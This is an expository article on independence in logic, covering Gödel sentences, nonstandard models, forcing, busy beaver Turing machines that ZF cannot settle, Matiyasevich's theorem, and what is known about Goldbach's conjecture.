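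### What entitles us to call the Gödel sentence true?

In the introduction to his 1931 paper, Gödel wrote that the truth of G "follows at once" because G says of itself that it is unprovable and it is indeed unprovable. In *On a fallacy concerning I-am-unprovable sentences* (2023), Lajevardi and Salehi argue that this inference is invalid without further assumptions. They take "G says of itself that it is unprovable" to mean that T proves that G is equivalent to "T has no proof of G". But if T has false theorems, this equivalence may be one of them.

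This happens in the enlarged version of ZFC from the last example, which refutes 0 = 1. The theory also proves its own inconsistency, and therefore that every statement, including 0 = 1, has a proof in it. So it proves that "0 = 1" and "0 = 1 has no proof in this theory" are both false, and hence equivalent. By this definition, 0 = 1 says of itself that it is unprovable. It is unprovable, since the theory is consistent, but it is false.

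This objection doesn't affect the G that Gödel constructed. Q proves that G is equivalent to its own unprovability in T, and Q is sound, so the equivalence is true and G is true if T is consistent. The objection does apply to arguments about all sentences that T proves equivalent to their own unprovability. Lajevardi and Salehi prove that all such sentences are true if and only if T is sound. They found the faulty argument in early editions of two standard logic textbooks, and the passage was later changed in both.

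We still have to ask how we know that T is consistent. In a 2003 exchange on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, Karlis Podnieks argued as a formalist that Gödel's results provide no examples of true but unprovable sentences. PA proves "if Con(T), then G", so someone who has proved Con(T) has also proved G, and without that proof both are only beliefs.

Avron (2003), in *Godel Sentence (a reply to Podnieks)*, answered that the challenge had been to give a true sentence that is unprovable *in PA*, and that Con(PA) is one. Avron accepted that nobody could give a convincing argument for the truth of a sentence that is unprovable in every sense, because the argument would itself be a proof. But Avron thought that anyone who accepts the whole numbers cannot honestly doubt that PA is consistent. Avron also argued that even a formalist has to accept that a given sentence either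 has a proof in a given system or does not. Con(T) is a claim of this kind, so it makes sense to call it true or false.

Podnieks is right that we can be no more confident of G than of Con(T), but G isn't doubtful when there are good grounds for accepting Con(T). For PA, those grounds include a proof of Con(PA) in ZFC. There is no comparable proof of Con(ZFC) from weaker axioms, because ZFC would then prove its own consistency, so calling ZFC's Gödel sentence true depends on other reasons for trusting ZFC.

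The same point counts against an argument that John Lucas made in 1961 and Roger Penrose later popularised. They held that human mathematicians can see that G is true although T cannot prove it, so the human mind is not a machine. But T proves "if Con(T), then G". To conclude that G is true, a mathematician would have to know that T is consistent, which Gödel's proof does not establish.

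## Does proving a statement independent show that it is true?

Proving a Pi-one statement independent of PA shows that it is true. Suppose someone shows that Goldbach's conjecture is independent of PA. If the conjecture were false, Q would refute it, by Sigma-one completeness, and so would PA, which contains Q. Since the conjecture is independent of PA, PA does not refute it, so it is true. The same argument works for every Pi-one statement and every theory containing Q.

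The argument uses only the fact that PA does not refute the conjecture. The headline of a ThatsMaths newspaper column, "if it’s unprovable, it must be true", is wrong if taken literally. For example, the statement "n² + n + 41 is prime for every n" is false, so PA, being sound, cannot prove it. Replacing "unprovable" with "irrefutable" would correct the headline.

An independent Sigma-one statement is false, by the same reasoning. If "program M halts" were true, Q would prove it, so if a theory containing Q does not prove it, M runs forever. The fact that a theory does not refute a Sigma-one statement gives no information about whether the statement is true. Hazen (2004), in *consistency of PA?*, gives the example of "PA is inconsistent", a Sigma-one statement. ZFC proves that PA does not refute it, but that is no reason to think it true.

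*Godel Sentence* (Grandy, 2003) states that if PA is consistent, then PA plus Goldbach's conjecture is consistent if and only if the conjecture is true. The argument above proves one direction of this equivalence. The other direction also needs the assumption that PA proves no false Sigma-one statements, because a consistent theory can still refute a true Pi-one statement.

### Which theory contains the proof?

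Showing that Goldbach's conjecture is independent of PA would also prove that it is true. This is not a contradiction, because the conjecture would have no proof in PA, while our proof would use a stronger theory.

Most of the argument can be formalised in PA. As Bill Tait pointed out in 1998, the formalised version of Sigma-one completeness lets PA prove that if it does not refute Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true. But if the conjecture is independent of PA, then PA cannot prove that it does not refute the conjecture, because it would then also prove the conjecture. In fact, PA cannot prove this even if it does prove the conjecture. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so if there is a statement that PA does not prove, PA is consistent. This implication is provable in PA, so if PA proved "PA does not prove 2 + 2 = 5", it would also prove Con(PA), which the second incompleteness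 theorem rules out. Similarly, no consistent theory containing PA can prove that there is a statement it does not prove.

A proof that a statement is independent of PA must therefore use axioms that PA lacks. ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, is strong enough for many such proofs. But ZF also proves everything that PA proves about whole numbers, including the conditional above, so if ZF proves that PA does not refute Goldbach's conjecture, it proves the conjecture in one more step. Berarducci, Fornasiero and Hamkins (2021), in *Is the twin prime conjecture independent of Peano Arithmetic?*, conclude that proving in ZF that a Pi-one statement is independent of PA always settles whether the statement is true. As Smith (2009) points out, showing that Goldbach's conjecture is independent is therefore at least as hard as proving it.

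Karlis Podnieks found this suspicious and wondered whether it was like the Michelson–Morley experiment, whose failure to detect the Earth's motion through the ether was an early sign of trouble for nineteenth-century physics. Hazen answered that it is normal. The step from "false" to "refutable" is so elementary that it can be carried out in any theory that can express the question.

A statement can also be independent of PA without ZF being able to prove that it is independent. Con(ZF) is an example, if ZF is consistent. Berarducci and colleagues note that ZF proves that PA does not prove Con(ZF). But if ZF also proved that PA does not refute Con(ZF), it would prove Con(ZF), which is impossible.

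Proving that Goldbach's conjecture is independent of ZFC would require a stronger theory, such as ZFC + Con(ZFC), and would also prove the conjecture in that theory. Mathematicians would probably accept that proof. Berarducci and colleagues wrote that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in ZF + Con(ZF) would surely count as genuine.

### Isn't it consistent to assume a counterexample?

If Goldbach's conjecture is independent of PA, we can add its negation to PA without creating a contradiction. The enlarged theory proves that some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes. It may seem strange to call the conjecture true when we can consistently assume it has a counterexample.

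By Gödel's completeness theorem, every consistent theory has a **model**, a collection of objects, with operations on them, that satisfies all the axioms. So if Goldbach's conjecture is independent of PA, then PA has a model containing an object c that is even, greater than 2 and not the sum of two primes, as the model defines these terms. But c can't be an ordinary number such as 4 or a trillion, because an ordinary counterexample would give a refutation in Q. It is larger than every number we could reach by counting up from 0. Logicians call c a nonstandard number, and a model that contains such numbers a **nonstandard model**.

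Every nonstandard model of PA begins with a copy of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. It also contains a number c such that c and its neighbours, …, c − 2, c − 1, c, c + 1, c + 2, …, are all larger than every ordinary number. Counting down from c never reaches 0. The numbers c/2, 2c and c² are each infinitely far from c and have their own blocks of neighbours, and there is another block between any two such blocks.

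We can show without using any independent statement that nonstandard models exist. We add a new symbol c to PA, with the axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on for every ordinary number. A proof of a contradiction could use only finitely many of these axioms, say those up to c > 1,000,000. The ordinary numbers satisfy PA and those axioms if c stands for 1,000,001, so there is no contradiction. The enlarged theory therefore has a model, and c is nonstandard in it.

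In *Is P Versus NP Formally Independent?*, Aaronson illustrates nonstandard numbers with an imaginary conversation. A questioner asks the axioms of ZF plus "ZF is inconsistent" which number encodes a proof of a contradiction. The answer is "X", which is greater than a billion and any other number the questioner can name, and X² + 100 is "Y". The questioner would like to add an axiom that every number can be reached from 0 by repeatedly adding 1, but the language of the theory cannot express this.

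No formula of arithmetic can separate the ordinary numbers from the others in a nonstandard model. Suppose a formula were true of exactly the ordinary numbers. It would be true of 0, and it would be true of n + 1 whenever it was true of n. By induction, it would then be true of every number in the model, including c, which is not an ordinary number.

A computer could not test c either. Stanley Tennenbaum proved in 1959 that no program can compute addition in a countable nonstandard model of PA, however we label the model's elements with ordinary numbers. The program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture tests only ordinary numbers, so it would run forever.

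One reason to count only the ordinary numbers is that the claim of independence is itself about them, since a proof has an ordinary finite number of symbols. PA proves that if Goldbach's conjecture is false, then PA refutes it, so this conditional also holds in the nonstandard model. Since the conjecture is false in that model, the model contains a nonstandard number that counts there as the code of a refutation. Anyone who accepts c as a genuine counterexample should also accept this as a genuine refutation, which would mean the conjecture is not independent of PA.

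### The continuum hypothesis and Pi-two statements

Georg Cantor proved that there are more real numbers than whole numbers. The continuum hypothesis is the claim that every infinite set of real numbers can be paired one-to-one with either the whole numbers or all the real numbers, so no size lies between the two. If ZFC is consistent, it can neither refute the hypothesis, as Gödel showed in 1938, nor prove it, as Paul Cohen showed in 1963.

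These results do not show whether the continuum hypothesis is true. A counterexample would be an infinite set of real numbers of intermediate size, and no finite computation could confirm that a set has that size. ZFC could therefore fail to refute the hypothesis even if a counterexample existed. Mathematicians also disagree about whether the hypothesis has a definite truth value. Aaronson's blog post *Floating in Platonic heaven* contrasts it with Goldbach's conjecture, whose truth determines whether a particular computer program ever halts. It is hard to imagine a physical process whose outcome depends on the continuum hypothesis.

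Even a statement about whole numbers can be independent and false if it is Pi-two. For example, suppose a program ignores its input, searches for a proof of 0 = 1 in PA and halts if it finds one. "This program halts on every input" is a Pi-two statement, and it is false because PA is consistent. But PA cannot refute it, since that would amount to proving Con(PA). Goodstein's theorem is also Pi-two and independent of PA, but it is true.

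Berarducci and colleagues construct a Pi-two statement that ZF proves to be independent of PA, although nobody knows whether it is true. Let A be Con(PA), and let B be Con(PA + A). Their statement is:

*If A, then B is true and there are infinitely many twin primes.*

ZF proves both A and B, so it proves that this statement is equivalent to the twin prime conjecture. If PA proved the statement, PA + A would prove B, the consistency of PA + A. If PA refuted the statement, it would prove A, because a conditional is false only when its "if" part is true. The second incompleteness theorem rules out both, so the statement is independent of PA.

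This does not show that the twin prime conjecture, in its usual form, is independent of PA. The proof that the two forms are equivalent uses A and B, and PA proves neither. The construction also works with Goldbach's conjecture in place of the twin prime conjecture. The resulting statement is not Pi-one in form, because it would also be true if PA were inconsistent, and the inconsistency of PA is a Sigma-one condition. So the argument from irrefutability to truth does not apply to it.

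### Why forcing leaves arithmetic unchanged

Cohen invented **forcing** to show that ZFC cannot prove the continuum hypothesis. The method starts with a model of ZFC and adds a new set, together with everything the axioms then require, to produce a larger model of ZFC called a forcing extension. Cohen chose the new set so that the continuum hypothesis fails in the extension. Set theorists have since used forcing to prove many other independence results.

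Forcing cannot show that Goldbach's conjecture is independent of ZFC. Atserias and Müller explain in *Partially Definable Forcing and Bounded Arithmetic* that a forcing extension has the same finite sets as the original model. It therefore has the same whole numbers, with the same addition and multiplication. An arithmetic statement refers only to these, so it is true in the extension exactly when it is true in the original model.

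Joseph Shoenfield's **absoluteness theorem** (1961) covers a much larger class of statements, those of the form "there is a set X of whole numbers such that, for every set Y of whole numbers, A(X, Y)", where A refers only to whole numbers and these two sets. Every model of ZF contains a model called its constructible universe, which has only the sets that must exist given the original model's ordinals (its whole numbers and their infinite continuation). Shoenfield proved that every statement of this form has the same truth value in a model as in its constructible universe. Forcing adds no ordinals, so M and its extension have the same constructible universe and must agree on all these statements. The theorem does not apply to the continuum hypothesis, which also refers to sets of real numbers.

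Shoenfield's theorem also limits Gödel's method, which was to show that the continuum hypothesis and the axiom of choice are true in the constructible universe. If ZF does not prove some arithmetic statement, then the statement is false in some model of ZF. It is therefore also false in that model's constructible universe, where both the continuum hypothesis and the axiom of choice hold, so ZF with these two axioms does not prove it either. For example, if Goldbach's conjecture can be proved in ZF with these axioms, it can be proved in ZF alone.

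Classical realizability is another way of building models, and Shoenfield's theorem does not apply to it. *Classical realizability and arithmetical formulæ* (2014) finds that this technique does not change the truth of arithmetic statements either.

Enayat (2007) points out in *Absoluteness of arithmetic* that, if ZF is consistent, some arithmetic statement is still true in one model of ZF and false in another, by the Gödel–Rosser theorem. These models have different whole numbers, and at least one of them contains nonstandard numbers, so forcing cannot turn one into the other.

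### What methods remain?

The main remaining way to show that a theory T does not prove a Pi-one statement is to show that T proves that the statement implies Con(T), the claim that T is consistent. If T also proved the statement, T would prove Con(T), which is impossible if T is consistent. Independence also requires that T not refute the statement, and to show this we generally have to prove the statement in a stronger theory.

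Saharon Shelah and Saul Kripke independently developed a way to find such statements for PA, described in Switzer's *Independence in Arithmetic* (2019). The method replaces an infinite model with a finite sequence of finite ranges of numbers, each long enough to contain all sums and products of numbers from the range before it. The statement "every number has a larger one" then counts as fulfilled if the next range always contains a larger number. This can turn a consistency statement into a statement about finite combinatorics. Switzer uses the method to obtain a true Pi-one statement about colourings that PA does not prove.

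Shelah's *Logical Dreams* mentions another approach, which is available for Pi-two statements. Suppose the statement is "for every n there is an m with P(n, m)". We can sometimes remove all numbers above a certain point from a nonstandard model of PA so that the remaining numbers still satisfy PA and include some n but no m with P(n, m). PA then does not prove the statement. This can't work for a Pi-one statement that is true in the original model, because removing numbers cannot create a counterexample.

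Shelah hoped that someone would find a counterpart of forcing for arithmetic and prove that the Riemann hypothesis is unprovable in PA but provable in a stronger theory. We now know that the hypothesis is true, so PA, being sound, does not refute it. The hypothesis is therefore independent of PA unless PA proves it. The existence of Alpöge's Lean proof does not settle this, because Lean's logic is much stronger than PA.

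A Pi-one statement can be independent of T without implying Con(T). Rosser's sentence is an example. Golshani (2026) turns such a sentence into a statement about tilings in *A true $\Pi^0_1$ sentence independence of PA*. The construction starts with a Turing machine that halts if and only if a Rosser sentence is false. It then uses earlier work by Robert Berger, and by Rachel Greenfeld and Terence Tao, to convert the machine into two finite tile shapes. Copies of these shapes can fill a certain infinite grid without overlapping if and only if the machine never halts.

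Golshani proves that the tiles can fill the infinite grid exactly if copies of them can cover every finite square portion of it. A computer can check any one portion, because there are only finitely many ways to place the tiles, so the statement that they can fill the grid is equivalent to a Pi-one statement. If ZFC is consistent, it neither proves nor refutes this statement, so adding either the statement or its negation to ZFC gives a consistent theory. The argument from irrefutability then shows that the statement is true, so the tiles can fill the grid.

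## How small are the programs and equations that set theory cannot settle?

If ZF is consistent, a program that searches it for a contradiction runs forever, but ZF cannot prove that it does. The Python version for ZFC was only four lines long because the function `proves_0_equals_1` hid the axioms, the rules of logic and the proof checker. To find out how small such a program can be, researchers write it as a Turing machine, in which every part has to be built from scratch. The smallest known machine for ZF, from October 2026, has 215 states.

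### States and busy beaver numbers

The machines in this contest have one endless tape, with a 0 or a 1 on each square. Each state has two instructions, one for each symbol that the machine may find on the current square. An instruction gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. Here is a machine with two states:

| State | If the square holds 0 | If the square holds 1 |
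|---|---|---|
| A | Write 1, move right, go to B | Write 1, move left, go to B |
| B | Write 1, move left, go to A | Write 1, move right, halt |

If it starts in state A on a tape full of 0s, it halts after six steps. The **busy beaver number** BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any n-state machine can take on a blank tape before halting. Six is the maximum for two states, so BB(2) = 6. BB(1) is 1, BB(3) is 21 and BB(4) is 107.

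The tape has to start blank because very small machines can simulate any program written on their tape. Aaronson argues in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* that with a blank tape, the number of states does measure a program's complexity, because that complexity can't be stored anywhere else.

Suppose that a machine M has k states and halts if and only if ZF is inconsistent. If ZF is consistent, it cannot prove any upper bound on BB(k), for the following reason:

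1. Suppose ZF proves that BB(k) is at most b.
2. M is in fact still running after b steps. ZF proves this too, because it takes only a finite calculation.
3. A k-state machine that is still running after BB(k) steps never halts, so ZF proves that M never halts.
4. ZF therefore proves Con(ZF), which is impossible.

The argument also covers every n above k, because we can add states to M that it never enters, so ZF cannot determine BB(n) for any n from k on. ZF does prove every true lower bound on BB(215), because if some 215-state machine halts after b steps, ZF proves that it does by Sigma-one completeness. But ZF proves no upper bound on BB(215). "BB(215) is at most b" is a Pi-one statement, since it means that for every t above b, no 215-state machine halts at step t.

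BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* credits Oscar Cunningham with observing that if we add the true value of BB(k) to PA as an axiom, PA can prove Con(ZF) by the same four-step argument. BB(215) therefore contains information that ZF lacks.

Other systems can prove that M never halts. Carneiro (2026), in *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)*, formally proves in Lean's type theory that ZF is consistent, with the law of excluded middle as the only extra assumption. Together with a proof that M does what its builders intended, this shows that M runs forever. It does not give the value of BB(215), which would also require settling whether each of the other 215-state machines halts.

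### From 7,910 states to 215

Yedidia and Aaronson cut the number of states from 340,943, in Adam Yedidia's 2015 thesis, to 7,910 in 2016. Aaronson estimated that a machine searching directly for contradictions in ZFC, written in their programming language, would have needed millions of states. Their machine instead searches for a counterexample to a statement about graphs, which takes much less code than searching through proofs. The statement is by Harvey Friedman, a logician who has looked since the 1960s for natural statements that set theory cannot prove.

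They also changed how they put the program into the machine. A compiler that turns each instruction into its own group of states produces a large, repetitive machine. Yedidia instead built an interpreter from about 4,000 states. The finished machine writes a compact program on its tape and then interprets it, which reduced the number of states roughly tenfold. Writing that program naively takes one state per bit. But every instruction in an n-state machine specifies a next state, so each state can carry about log n bits. A trick by Ben-Amram and Petersen stores the program in those bits, for a further reduction of up to a factor of five.

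The 7,910-state machine is based on Friedman's statement, so to conclude that it runs forever, we have to assume the consistency of SRP, a theory with much stronger axioms than ZFC. The construction also relies on a result of Friedman's that has no published proof.

Stefan O'Rear removed both problems in May 2016 with machines that search directly for contradictions. Aaronson reported O'Rear's machines of 5,349 and then 1,919 states in *Three announcements*. They use the axioms as formulated in Metamath, a proof-checking system with very simple rules. O'Rear later reduced the number of states to 748.

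O'Rear's 748-state machine omits two axioms of ZFC, the axiom of choice and the axiom of regularity, which forbids sets that contain themselves. Matthew House explains, in notes by Ligocki and House, why the machine still halts if and only if ZFC is inconsistent. Even without regularity, one can define the sets that arise in stages from the empty set, and prove that all the axioms of ZF hold if "every set" means "every set of this kind". A contradiction in ZF would therefore translate, line by line, into a contradiction in the smaller theory. A similar argument, using the sets in Gödel's constructible universe, works for the axiom of choice.

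Andrew Wade wrote a new compiler and reached 432 states in August 2025. House then built two variants of Wade's machine. One replaced the axioms of set theory with a single axiom schema, which is enough to interpret PA, and had 372 states. The other kept ZF, added choice and a powerful axiom about infinite sets, and had 493. Each large change in the theory's strength altered the total by only about 60 states, so most of Wade's machine must handle logic and the search for proofs.

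In October 2026 the record fell four times in eleven days. The table leaves out a few intermediate steps.

| States | Date | Found by | Formal verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Yedidia and Aaronson | None |
| 1,919 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear | None |
| 748 | 2016 | Stefan O'Rear | None |
| 745 | July 2023 | Johannes Riebel | None |
| 643 | July 2024 | Rohan Ridenour | None |
| 432 | August 2025 | Andrew Wade | None |
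| 335 | 11 October 2026 | Jeff Ketchersid | None listed |
| 254 | 13 October 2026 | Mira, with ChatGPT | Rocq proof by Ketchersid, with Claude |
| 230 | 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer, with ChatGPT | Rocq proof, with GPT and Claude |
| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov | Rocq proof, with Claude |

Part of the reduction in size came from choosing a better theory. The theory behind the 230-state machine is consistent exactly when ZFC is, but theHigherGeometer (2026) points out on Mastodon that it seems to have just one axiom schema.

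The proofs in Rocq (formerly Coq), a proof checker like Lean, matter because a list of several hundred instructions can easily contain a mistake. Shawn Ligocki wrote that all the machines down to 432 states were "susceptible to minor bugs" and that nobody, as far as Ligocki knew, had tried to verify them formally. Running the machines is not a useful test. None of the machines from 2016 halted in a day or so, but a machine built with the same tools to check whether every perfect square is less than 5 took over an hour to reach the counterexample, 9.

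On 16 November 2026, a contributor called svennik-alt-account used ChatGPT to find a 192-state machine that halts if and only if New Foundations is inconsistent, according to theHigherGeometer (2026). New Foundations is an alternative set theory that Willard Quine proposed in 1937. The machine does not break the record for ZF, because ZF is stronger than New Foundations and can prove New Foundations consistent. But New Foundations is stronger than PA, so 192 states are enough for a machine that runs forever without PA being able to prove it.

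### How low could the limit be?

ZF does determine BB(5), which is 47,176,870. An online collaboration proved this value after two years of work and announced it in July 2024 in bbchallenge's *BB(5) = 47,176,870*. Checking the proof takes about ten hours on a laptop. There are $24^{10}$, or about 63 trillion, ways to fill in the table of a five-state machine. Most are redundant, for example because they differ only in the names of the states, so the proof deals with about 180 million. It shows that each of these machines either halts within 47,176,870 steps or never halts.

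Each claim that a particular machine never halts is a small Pi-one statement, and most are easy to prove. *Coq proof of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) reports that a test for loops determined whether 175,373,810 machines halt, and 126,994,099 of them run forever. Others needed individual proofs. When Marcelo Fornet translated the result into Lean with Claude in July 2026, two machines, Skelet #1 and Skelet #17, were left for separate work, according to BusyBeaverWiki's monthly newsletter *TMBR* (2026). Rocq's logic is stronger than ZF, so a Rocq proof does not automatically give a proof in ZF, but the proof of the fifth value uses only methods available in ZF. The smallest n for which ZF cannot determine BB(n) is therefore between 6 and 215.

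BB(6) is still unknown, but BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* records a proof from June 2025 that it is enormous. A tower of eight 10s, $10^{10^{10^{\cdots}}}$, gives the number of 10s in a second tower, which gives the number of 10s in a third, and BB(6) is larger than the third. Finding its exact value requires settling whether a six-state machine called Antihydra halts. This machine starts with 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2, rounding down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and so on. It halts if the odd numbers so far ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. That looks extremely unlikely, since the even numbers have an early lead and the two kinds seem about equally common, but this is not a proof. BusyBeaverWiki counted 1,214 undecided six-state machines in February 2026 and reported in September that AI solvers were speeding up the work.

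In *The Busy Beaver Frontier* (2020), Aaronson conjectured that ZF fails to determine BB(20) and that PA fails to determine BB(10). After the new bounds on BB(6), he wondered in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* whether ZFC might fail to determine BB(n) for n as low as 7, 8 or 9, because very small machines had turned out to be capable of far more than expected. A commenter, Joshua Zelinsky, added that extremely fast growth is one known source of unprovability. Goodstein's theorem is an example, because its sequences take so long to end. When another commenter asked why the size of BB(6) should affect the limit for ZFC, Aaronson replied, "Truthfully I have no idea", but thought that any earlier estimate should come down.

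This is weak evidence. A long run that ends doesn't prevent a proof, because ZF proves that every halting machine halts. The machines that ZF cannot settle run forever, and the size of BB(6) is only indirect evidence about them, because it shows how complicated a six-state machine can be. The conjectures would also be hard to confirm. As far as House knows, every record since O'Rear's first comes from a machine that tests a theory's consistency, and such a machine needs enough states to encode the rules of logic. A ten-state machine would probably do something more like Antihydra, and nobody knows how to show that ZF cannot settle a machine of that kind.

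### Machines for Goldbach and Riemann

A search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture needs no axioms or proof checker, so it fits into a much smaller machine. Yedidia and Aaronson's version had 4,888 states because it included the 4,000-state interpreter. Within weeks, readers of Aaronson's blog had built machines by hand with 43 and 27 states. Yedidia checked the 43-state machine by running it in a simulator. The 27-state machine, by a reader who signed as "code golf addict", was not proved correct until Leng (2024), in *27-state Turing machine and Goldbach's conjecture*, verified it in Lean. Leng then noticed that two of its states were identical and that one case could never occur, which reduced the machine to 25 states.

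Anyone who knew BB(25) could in principle settle Goldbach's conjecture by running this machine for that many steps. In practice, nobody will determine BB(25) without first settling the conjecture, as Aaronson pointed out about a similar case. Similarly, determining BB(15) requires settling Erdős's conjecture about powers of 2 in base 3.

Yedidia and Aaronson built a 5,372-state machine that halts if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. O'Rear cut it to 1,008 states, and then to 744 with Aaronson and Yuri Matiyasevich. Now that the hypothesis has a proof, one state is enough. A machine that moves right forever meets the same condition, because it never halts and the hypothesis is not false. The same will be true of Goldbach's conjecture if someone proves it. So the 25 states for Goldbach and the 744 for Riemann partly measure what people did not know when they built the machines. The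 limit for ZF does not depend on what people know. A one-state loop runs forever, as M does, but ZF can prove this only for the loop.

### Equations without solutions

Every Pi-one statement is also equivalent to the claim that some polynomial equation has no solution in whole numbers. Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson did much of the work towards this result, and Matiyasevich completed it in 1970. Their theorem concerns sets of whole numbers that a program can list, meaning that the program, if it runs forever, prints every member of the set and nothing else:

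*For every set S that a program can list, there is a polynomial p with whole-number coefficients (possibly negative) such that a number a belongs to S if and only if $p(a, x_1, \dots, x_k) = 0$ has a solution in whole numbers $x_1, \dots, x_k$.*

The equation a − (x + 2)(y + 2) = 0 has a solution in non-negative integers x and y exactly when a is composite. For example, x = y = 39 is a solution when a = 1681, but there is no solution when a = 1601 because 1601 is prime.

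To turn Goldbach's conjecture into an equation, we apply the theorem to halting programs:

1. Give every program a number. A single program can list the numbers of all the programs that halt, by running them all in turn for more and more steps.
2. The theorem therefore provides a polynomial $p(a, x_1, \dots, x_k)$ that has a solution exactly when program number a halts.
3. Let g be the number of the program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. Then $p(g, x_1, \dots, x_k) = 0$ has no solution if and only if the conjecture is true.

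The same steps work for any Pi-one statement. In 1900, David Hilbert asked for a method of deciding whether any given equation of this kind has a solution. The steps also show that no program can do this, because such a program could be used to solve the halting problem.

Combining equations is a simple part of the proof. The equations p = 0 and q = 0 both hold exactly when p² + q² = 0, and at least one holds exactly when pq = 0. It is harder to express that *every* step in the record of a computation follows from the step before, since an equation can only require that certain numbers exist. Davis, Putnam and Robinson showed in 1961 that this is possible if the equations may contain powers with unknown exponents, such as $2^x$. The record becomes the digits of a few huge numbers, and arithmetic on those numbers checks all the digits at once.

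The remaining step was to replace the powers with polynomials. Solutions of a polynomial equation can grow exponentially. For example, x² − 2y² = 1 has the solutions (3, 2), (17, 12) and (99, 70), each almost six times as large as the last. Robinson had shown that powers could be eliminated if some polynomial equation related a number n to a second number that grows roughly exponentially with n. Matiyasevich found such an equation using the Fibonacci numbers.

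We can measure the size of these equations by their degree or by their number of unknowns. We can always bring the degree down to 4 by adding unknowns. For example, we can replace x³ with xu and add the condition u = x². We continue until every condition has degree at most 2, then combine the conditions into one equation by moving all terms to one side in each and setting the sum of the squares to zero. James Jones showed in 1982 that one degree-4 equation with 58 unknowns can cover every listable set, with only the values of a few parameters changing from set to set. Nine unknowns are also enough, but then the degree is about $1.6 \times 10^{45}$.

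Merlin Carl and Boris Moroz carried out the construction for set theory in 2012, four years before the first of the small Turing machines. They built a polynomial equation with one parameter, t, that has a solution exactly when formula number t is provable in pure logic. They could apply it to set theory because NBG, which proves the same theorems about sets as ZFC, has finitely many axioms, unlike ZFC. A single formula can therefore express "The axioms of NBG lead to a contradiction", and its number is substituted for t. According to BusyBeaverWiki, the resulting equation has a solution if and only if NBG is inconsistent. If ZFC is consistent, the equation has no solution, but ZFC cannot prove that.

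## Could Goldbach's conjecture be true and unprovable?

Logicians designed the programs and equations in the last section so that set theory could not settle them. Goldbach's conjecture was not designed for that purpose. Mathematicians have been trying to prove it since 1742, and as of December 2026 it is still open. It is almost certainly true, but nobody knows whether ZFC proves it.

### What is known so far

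*Empirical verification of the even Goldbach conjecture and computation of prime gaps* (Oliveira e Silva, Herzog and Pardi, 2014) confirmed the conjecture for every even number up to 4 × 10^18. *A Lock-Free, GPU-Resident Architecture for the Verification of Goldbach's Conjecture* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports that this is still the peer-reviewed record. Llorente-Saguer's own program reached 10^13 in 54 minutes on one graphics card. Its first version marked some composite numbers as prime (2.7% of them in one test), so it could have accepted a false pair of primes with no sign of the error in its output. Llorente-Saguer fixed the bug and repeated the check.

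Harald Helfgott proved in 2013 a weaker conjecture, that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. The method splits the number of solutions into a main term and an error. Helfgott showed that the error is smaller than the main term for every odd number above 10^27, and computers had already checked the smaller ones. With two primes instead of three, nobody knows how to show that the error is small enough for every even number, but it is small enough for most of them. Hugh Montgomery and Robert Vaughan proved in 1975 that for large x, at most $x^{1-\delta}$ even numbers up to x are not the sum of two primes, where δ is a fixed positive number.

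Chen Jingrun announced in 1966 that every sufficiently large even number is the sum of a prime and a number with at most two prime factors. A more recent theorem uses the scores from Pólya's conjecture, where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number of them. Primes score −1, so Goldbach's conjecture implies that every even number above 2 is the sum of two numbers that score −1. Alexander Mangerel proved this weaker statement in 2024 for sufficiently large even numbers, assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra proved it for every even number above 2 without that assumption, as 新智元 reported, and Lean accepted the proof.

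The hard part is to show that for every prime p above 3, 2p is the sum of two numbers u and v with score +1, as in 10 = 4 + 6. The rest follows by multiplication. Take any even number 2m above 2:

1. If m has score −1, then 2m = m + m.
2. If m has score +1 and a prime factor p above 3, write m = pk. Then k has score −1, so ku and kv also have score −1, and they add up to 2m.
3. If m has score +1 and no prime factors except 2 and 3, then 2m is a multiple of 8 = 3 + 5, 12 = 5 + 7 or 18 = 5 + 13 by a number with score +1, and multiplying the sum by that number keeps both scores at −1.

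The hard part is a proof by contradiction. If some 2p had no such u and v, the scores would have to respect multiplication among remainders on division by p, so every square remainder would have score +1. But some prime has a square remainder, and primes have score −1.

This is still far from Goldbach's conjecture, because about half of all numbers have score −1, but only about one in 43 numbers near 4 × 10^18 is prime.

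People also regularly announce proofs of the full conjecture. Qazaqzeh and Rawashdeh (2026), in *An Elementary Proof of the Binary Goldbach Conjecture*, use induction on n to argue that the number of ways to write 2n as a sum of two primes grows in proportion to n/(ln n)², where ln is the natural logarithm. The induction fails because a growth rate is a property of the whole sequence, so it can't be proved for one n and carried to the next. A proof checker would reject this step, but someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the conjecture. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote a deliberately faulty version of the conjecture in Lean, using subtraction that never goes below 0. In this version, the primes 3 and 3 count as a solution for every even number from 6 up, and the checkers accepted the proof.

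### How unlikely is a counterexample?

Near a large number n, about one number in ln n is prime. Suppose that each number is prime at random with this probability. We can then estimate how many ways there are to write n = 4 × 10^18 as a sum of two primes:

1. ln n is about 42.8.
2. There are n/2 = 2 × 10^18 ways to write n as a + b with a no larger than b.
3. Each of a and b is prime with probability of about 1/42.8, so both are prime with probability of about 1/1,835.
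4. The expected number of solutions is 2 × 10^18 / 1,835, or about 1.1 × 10^15.

If the pairs were independent, the probability that none of them works would be about $e^{-1.1 \times 10^{15}}$. That is one in a number with about 470 trillion digits. The same calculation for smaller numbers gives:

| n | Estimated solutions | Actual solutions | Probability of none in this model |
|---|---|---|---|
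| 100 | 2.4 | 6 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 28 | 1 in 36,000 |
| 10,000 | 59 | 127 | 1 in 4 × 10^25 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,620 | 5,402 | 1 in 10^1138 |
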